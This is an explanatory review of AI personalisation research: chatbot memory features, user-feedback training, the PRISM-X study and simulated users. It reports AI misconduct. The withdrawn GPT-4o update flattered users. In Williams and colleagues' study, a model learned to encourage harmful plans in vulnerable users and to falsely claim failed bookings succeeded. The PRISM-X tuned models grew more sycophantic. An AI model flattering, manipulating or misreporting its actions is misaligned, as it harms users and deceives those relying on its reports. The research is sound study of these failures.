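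By late 2026, both ChatGPT and Claude had memory features that work much like these written notes. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail. The newer version of its memory keeps a continually updated summary, while the older one keeps a list of separate items. Users can correct the summary or tell ChatGPT not to mention something again. They can also use custom instructions to tell ChatGPT directly what it should know and how it should respond.

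Claude saves memories as separate topics during a conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Users can read, edit or delete each topic, and corrections apply to later conversations. Each project has its own memory, which can keep preferences for one project from affecting work in another. By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive topics such as health or religion. Claude can search past chats when a user on a paid plan asks about them.

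These features appear to change the prompt rather than the model's weights. OpenAI says on another help page that it may add relevant information from past conversations to new ones, as it does with custom instructions. Anthropic describes its chat search as retrieval, which looks up text and gives it to the model. Neither company describes training a separate model for each user. OpenAI may also use personal chats and memories to improve the models it serves to everyone, unless the user turns this off in a separate setting.

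ChatGPT keeps saved memories until the user deletes them, while details from past chats can change as ChatGPT updates what it treats as useful. In both products, deleting a conversation doesn't necessarily remove what the assistant learned from it, so the user may have to delete the memory separately.

### When users reward the wrong thing

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time. Three days after completing the release, it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered or agreed with users more than accuracy or their interests justified. This included validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

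OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer training data. Each change looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. It found that memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so in general.

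A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on predicted ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.58. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64, and training pushes the model towards flattery. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI didn't publish its weights or measure how much the ratings contributed.

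OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the sycophantic update. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't easily show whether they like it for the wrong reasons.

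The company promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, test for sycophancy before each release, and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also planned to give users more control over ChatGPT's personality. Both statements appeared within days of the withdrawal, so they could not report whether these changes worked.

An earlier experiment suggests that a general test for sycophancy may not be enough. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users. Some of these users described a harmful plan, such as returning to drug use, and rewarded the model for encouraging it. When only 2% of users behaved this way, the model learned to identify them from their background and encourage their harmful plans, while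 still giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

The earlier game with two responses explains why. A model that can tell the groups apart earns better ratings than one that treats everyone alike, so training on ratings pushes it to tell them apart. Ordinary raters are less exposed to this because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its response, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most raters share.

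In another of the study's tasks, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users rated that more highly than hearing about the error. Even users who dislike flattery could reward this claim, since they didn't know the booking had failed. Asking for feedback after the user has seen the outcome, as PAHF does, would help with this kind of deception, but not with users who approve of the harm.

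Williams and colleagues tested two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety data into the training. Even when it made up as much as 75% of the data, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour towards vulnerable users, though it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. They also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

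Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting responses to the kinds of users and requests that appeared in training, which usually only the developer can do. Average win rates can miss the problem too. If a model harms 2% of users and serves the rest equally well, its average win rate falls by at most two percentage points. Jin and colleagues' evaluation of 100 users would be unlikely to detect a drop that small.

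These experiments used small models and simulated users whose flaws the researchers wrote into the prompts. The results show that training on ratings can teach a model to target a vulnerable minority, but not how many real users would reward such behaviour.

A developer could reduce the risk by limiting what unrequested feedback can change. An agent could learn from edits and ratings how long and how formal its replies should be, while its rules about reporting errors and warning of danger stay the same for every user. The boundary won't always be clear. If a user keeps deleting the paragraph about risks, the agent may learn to write shorter drafts and may shorten them by omitting the warning.

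## Does adapting to individuals work with real people?

Researchers test most personalisation methods on simulated users. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) looked at 31 papers on personalisation from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, and found only two that had run studies with real end users. PRISM-X is the most direct test of preference learning because the people whose feedback had trained the models came back to judge them.

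### The PRISM-X experiment

Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM participants back about two years after they had rated chatbot responses. The 530 who returned were born in 52 countries. They compared four models without knowing which was which:

- a generic model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with no extra training
- a pooled model, the same Llama after DPO training on all PRISM participants' ratings together
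- an individual model, trained on the same ratings with P-DPO, which learned a vector for each participant
- a prompted model, a Llama with no extra training but with a description of the participant in its prompt

Some of these descriptions contained only demographic facts. Others also included the participant's own account of how an AI should behave and a profile that GPT-4o wrote from their PRISM conversations.

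Each participant made the comparison four times, once each on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. Only the emotional wellbeing topic was new since PRISM. Each time, they wrote an opening prompt, saw the four responses side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked to the models for at least two minutes, ranked the four conversations, rated each from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a week's subscription.

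| Model | Picked first after the opening prompt | Rating, compared with generic | Weekly price, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | **31.8%** | **+5.78** | **+$0.43** |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Training on people's preferences clearly helped, but the pooled model achieved about three-quarters of the individual model's gain in ratings. The individual model's ratings were only 1.46 points higher than the pooled model's, though this difference was statistically significant. The differences in first choices and price narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests, and the two models' rankings after the full conversations did not differ significantly.

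The tuned models also wrote longer opening responses, averaging 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would pick a response, so the tuned models' 49 extra characters would multiply their odds by about 1.25. The individual model's actual odds were 1.46 times the generic model's, and the pooled model's were 1.31 times. Length could therefore account for more than half of the individual model's advantage, most of the pooled model's, and nearly all of the prompted model's disadvantage.

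When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the individual model kept a significant advantage over the generic one, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more. They conclude that adapting to individuals has benefits beyond longer responses. This is plausible, but both comparisons are with the generic model, so they don't directly measure the gap between the individual and pooled models. Adjusting for length may also remove a real benefit, since a 60-word response can be more useful than a 50-word one.

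How poorly the prompted model did depended on its prompt. Its conversations averaged 52 points when the prompt gave only demographic facts, and 59, about the same as the generic model's, when it gave the full profile. In Kirk and colleagues' published example of a profile, GPT-4o describes a retired man who values cooperation and favours structured, neutral, factual replies. Most people like factual replies, so a profile like this does little to help a model tell him apart from other people. Kirk and colleagues also caution that they used small models and hadn't optimised the prompts, so the result is weak evidence about the memory features in ChatGPT or Claude, which use much stronger models.

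### Why individual training added so little

The small gap is consistent with people wanting different things. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed the PRISM data in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* and found stable differences in how much weight participants gave to several features of a response, especially its length. But the median participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate that person's weights well. Information about the individual improved predictions of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a stronger pooled model improved them by 1.11. PRISM-X trained its individual model on the same dataset, so we should expect a small gain even if people's tastes differ.

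P-DPO also limited how far the model could adapt. Each participant's vector was a mixture of ten shared components, so only ten numbers were specific to that person. Half of the training loss used the generic vector instead, which encouraged the model to learn what everyone liked. Another method might learn more from the same ratings, although other methods' gains on PRISM have also been small.

The pooled model also had some information about its users, because participants wrote their own prompts, and a prompt can reveal a good deal about its author. If people who ask about scripture tend to like a certain kind of reply, a model trained on pooled data can learn to give that kind of reply to questions about scripture. Kirk and colleagues suggest that returning participants may have raised the same topics in the same style as before, in which case the pooled model had already adapted to them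 to some extent. Prompts would reveal less about individual users to an agent that handles near-identical requests from everyone, such as "summarise this report".

Responses also had little room to differ, because the researchers told every model to write about 50 words and the PRISM responses used in training had the same limit. Someone who wants a full page with headings, or a single blunt sentence, could hardly express that preference in the original study or have it met in the new one.

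All the participants in the experiment had contributed training data, so it didn't measure adaptation to a new user from a few answers. It also didn't show anyone a model with another participant's vector, so it couldn't separate the benefit of the right vector from any general effect of P-DPO training. And an average of 1.46 points could combine large gains for some people with losses for others. Shenfeld and colleagues saw that kind of variation in their smaller test of PReF.

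### Training amplified what people rewarded

Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the models' messages for several traits on a scale from 1 to 10. The two tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the other models on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting like a friend rather than a tool), and 0.46 higher on specificity. They were also slightly less willing to commit to an opinion.

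The first three changes went with higher ratings. Among responses of the same length, ratings were 4.88 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.25 for each point of sycophancy and 1.11 for each point of relationship-seeking. Multiplying these by how much the models changed gives rating differences of about 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. These correlations don't prove that sycophancy raised the ratings, but they suggest that it contributed less than specificity did.

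The traits also built up during conversations. When a participant's message was one point more sycophantic, the tuned model's reply was about 0.15 points more sycophantic, and sycophantic replies predicted slightly more sycophancy from the participant. Short-term ratings may therefore favour a model that serves people badly over months. OpenAI ran into the same risk with a GPT-4o update, which it withdrew. Pooled training is enough to cause the problem. Kirk and colleagues measured the change for both tuned models together, so their figures don't show whether individual training makes it worse.

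### Simulated users compared with the people they imitate

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. It received the participant's demographics and what they had written about their values and how an AI should behave. In the easier version, it read the participant's four real conversations and ranked them. In the more realistic version, it held its own conversations with the four models before ranking them.

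Both versions of the simulation matched the broad order of the human results, with the tuned models ahead of the generic one and the prompted one last. The correlation with the human results was at least 0.98, though across only four models. But when GPT-4o read the real conversations, it ranked the pooled model above the individual one, so a researcher relying on that simulation would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the comparison that matters most for personalisation.

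Predictions for individuals were much worse. GPT-4o identified a participant's favourite model in 40.1% of trials when it read their conversations and in 32.3% when it held its own conversations. Guessing at random would succeed 25% of the time. The participants' own ratings identified their top-ranked model 68.8% of the time, so even the better version closed only about a third of the gap between chance and a person's own consistency. Always naming the individual model, which requires no information about the person, would have been right about 33% of the time by the odds that Kirk and colleagues report. The more realistic simulation, in which GPT-4o held its own conversations, did no better than that.

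A simulator can get the average right in this way because its rankings reflect many general human tastes. GPT-4o ranked longer, more specific and more sycophantic conversations higher about as reliably as people did, and the tuned models' conversations had more of all three qualities. Errors unrelated to the models also cancel out over many trials. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked whichever model came first in its prompt as the best 44.9% of the time and whichever came last only 7.2% of the time. The researchers had shuffled the order, so this bias barely affected the averages, but it made many of the individual predictions wrong.

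The simulated users also behaved differently from real participants in conversation. They preferred safe policy questions such as universal basic income, while real participants brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. Simulated users resembled one another more than real participants did, wrote polished prose and repeated details from their own profiles. On the scale from 1 to 10, their messages averaged 3.41 for sycophancy, compared with 1.18 for real participants' messages. When a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model's next reply became less so, which reverses part of the feedback described above. A simulation could therefore miss mutual flattery that escalates in conversations with real users.

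### Why a method can work in simulation and fail with people

A simulated user chooses by following a description, so a personalisation method succeeds in simulation if it infers that description, even if real preferences are less simple. Suppose a simulated user picks the reply that fits their description 95% of the time. A method that always produces the fitting reply will win 95% of comparisons. Now suppose that only one in five of a real person's choices depends on the description, and the rest depend on things the method hasn't learned. The same method would win 95% of the first group and half of the rest, which is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 59% overall.

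Balepur and colleagues found a contrast of this kind with MyScholarQA, a tool that reads papers a researcher has selected, infers their interests and writes literature reports for them. Before writing, it suggests ways to tailor the report. Language-model judges who saw a synthetic user's profile preferred the personalised suggestions to generic ones in 91% to 95% of comparisons. Five real users in an early trial liked about 60% of both kinds. (All five did prefer the final personalised report to a generic one, but they had chosen how to tailor it themselves.)

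The researchers then interviewed 21 people as they used a later version. These users were satisfied with 73% of its profiles, suggestions and reports, but they also exposed nine kinds of error that the automatic tests had missed. For example, a profile might overstate someone's expertise, or a tailored suggestion might stray from the question. Language models' predictions of the users' satisfaction were never more accurate than always guessing the most common answer.

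*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested learning from edits with a simplified version of Gao and colleagues' set-up. Simulated users and real people revised summaries for an assigned audience, such as children watching television. With GPT-4o as the user, two learning methods produced summaries that needed less revision after a single edited example, then stopped improving. With people, the method that put past edits in the prompt didn't improve significantly.

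The other method, which kept a running list of preferences, did improve with people, but perhaps only because they got tired and edited less. They mostly deleted sentences without rewriting anything, while the simulated users kept rewriting. The simulated users' summaries for children averaged 157 tokens (words or word fragments), compared with 88 for people's. After exclusions, only 30 people remained across three groups, so the study was too small to show which method is better. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that CIPHER would reduce editing as much with people as it did with a user simulated by GPT-4, the only kind it was tested on.

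Kirk and colleagues stress that they tested a common but basic simulator, GPT-4o with a written persona. Simulators given more information about a person do better on some tasks. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes agents built from long interviews that matched people's survey answers 86% as accurately as the people themselves did on a retest. Another set of agents, built from more than 500 answers per person, reached about 88% by the same measure but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested. These ratios look high partly because many survey answers are easy to guess. In PRISM-X, random guessing would score 36% by this measure, and GPT-4o scored 58% at best.

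Good average accuracy can again hide a failure to represent individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could answer personality questionnaires as particular people would. In many tests, the models' answers stayed close to the population norm, which gives a low average error but little information about anyone unusual. GPT-4 did best, though only for some traits.

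Other researchers are training simulators on real conversations. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) improves the written description that a simulator follows. A language model describes a real user, a simulator acts out the description, and a judge compares the result with the real conversation and suggests corrections. Ten rounds raised the average fidelity score from 3.41 to 6.10 out of 10. Some of that gain may come from copying more of the original conversation into the description, but the paper also reports better simulations on tasks the description hadn't covered.

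*HumanLM* (2026) trains a simulator to match what users seem to be thinking as well as what they write. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards messages that a judge can't distinguish from the real user's. But a simulator could imitate someone's writing perfectly and still fail to predict which reply they prefer. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) comes closer to testing that ability by checking whether simulators criticise an assistant at the same points as real users did, and whether their ratings agree.

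### Other studies with real users

In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026), three volunteers judged which of two replies better fitted a preference that the researchers had written down. The new method won about 56% of these comparisons, with ties counted as half, which shows that it follows a stated preference somewhat better than a prompt does. The volunteers did not judge replies by their own preferences, so this evaluation does not test whether the method suits the person it serves.

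People may also be easier to satisfy when they are playing a role. In the UserAlign study, the chosen reply about food beat the default 89.2% of the time when people played a persona and 85.8% when they followed their own tastes. For images, the figures were 90.0% and 82.4%. Either gap could be due to chance, but Pădurean and colleagues also found a difference in the same direction after half as many comparisons.

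In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied a longer period of use. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had a summary of a detailed survey about the person, another's had summaries of earlier sessions, and a control group's had neither. People rated both personalised chatbots about 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations higher than the control on how personalised they felt, but did not find them more useful, competent or appropriate.

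Participants in both personalised groups were also less inclined to take the chatbot's advice after the first session. The group with conversation memory had no earlier sessions at that point, so the cause may have been the instructions to personalise rather than information about the participants. The researchers designed the study to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed a small benefit. PRISM-X could detect a small benefit more easily because each participant judged all four models, which would largely cancel out differences in how generously people rate.

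*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) tested memory over an even longer period. Forty people kept a diary with a chatbot for four months, and each session randomly used one of seven kinds of memory. All seven included a summary of past conversations, and six added access to some or all of the earlier messages. The chatbot's accuracy on standard memory tests ranged from 19.7% with the summary alone to 70.1% with the full history. Average satisfaction hardly changed, staying within 0.06 standard deviations of the summary-only condition.

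One reason is that memory seldom mattered. Sumida and colleagues found clear references to earlier conversations in only about 3.5% of sessions. Another is that the chatbot often failed to use the history it had. When users alluded to something from an earlier conversation, the version with the full history could answer 78.8% of direct questions about it but showed any memory of it in only 22.2% of its natural replies. In one case, a user planned to relax with music the chatbot had recommended. The chatbot wished the user a peaceful moment but named none of the artists, though it could list them when asked. Satisfaction was 0.56 standard deviations higher in sessions where the chatbot did pick up such a reference, but this is a correlation from only 48 sessions.

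The table sets the main studies side by side.

| Study | People | What the system knew about each person | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 530 | Ratings from about six conversations, two years old | Training on everyone's ratings | 1.46 points higher out of 100 |
| Pădurean and colleagues | 960, in several groups | 10 comparisons of replies to the same request | The model's default reply | Won 85.8% (food, own tastes) |
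| Singh and colleagues | 50 | Comparisons made just before | Llama 3.2 3B, at similar length | Won 68.2% |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 28 (individual results shown for 25) | 15 comparisons | Ordinary GPT-4o | Won 67% |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | A survey or summaries of up to four sessions | No personal information | No more useful or competent |
| Sumida and colleagues | 40 (29 in the satisfaction analysis) | Up to four months of messages | A summary only | No change in satisfaction |
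| Balepur and colleagues | 21 | Papers each person selected | Nothing | 73% of outputs satisfactory |

None of the three studies with high win rates included a pooled model like PRISM-X's in their tests with people. That comparison matters because PRISM-X's individual model also beat the generic model comfortably, but beat the pooled one only slightly. Singh and colleagues did remove one source of bias by telling the base model to write about as much as their own model, roughly 250 words.

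UserAlign's result is the most convincing, because users compared replies to the same request they wanted answered. Ten judgements about what to have for dinner tonight should reveal more about what a user wants to eat than six old conversations about politics. But comparing 20 replies also helps to find the one that most people would like best, and the study didn't separate this effect from the benefit of learning the individual's preferences.

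### Which methods people accept

After the PRISM-X conversations, Kirk and colleagues asked participants about six ways an AI could learn what they want. Participants rated each for usefulness, comfort and the control it gave them. Methods that use explicit input, such as stated preferences or ratings of responses, averaged 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences without asking. Participants found psychological characteristics and physical responses the least acceptable sources. Chat history came in between, because people considered it useful but felt it took away some control.

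People therefore prefer the kind of learning that requires the most effort from them. These participants may mind the effort less than most people, since they had volunteered and been paid to rate chatbots twice. Nobody asked them how many questions they would answer in daily use. An agent that learns from chat history could give users more control by showing them what it has inferred. The researchers who tried MyScholarQA could edit its profile of them and see which of their papers supported each statement, and one wanted the tool to be "as transparent as possible".

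Users' written requests may also be an easy way to learn their preferences. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM participants' broad priorities, such as factuality or creativity, didn't predict how much they rewarded longer responses. But participants who had asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Asking users on a settings page whether they value concise replies may therefore reveal less than one complaint that a reply was too long.
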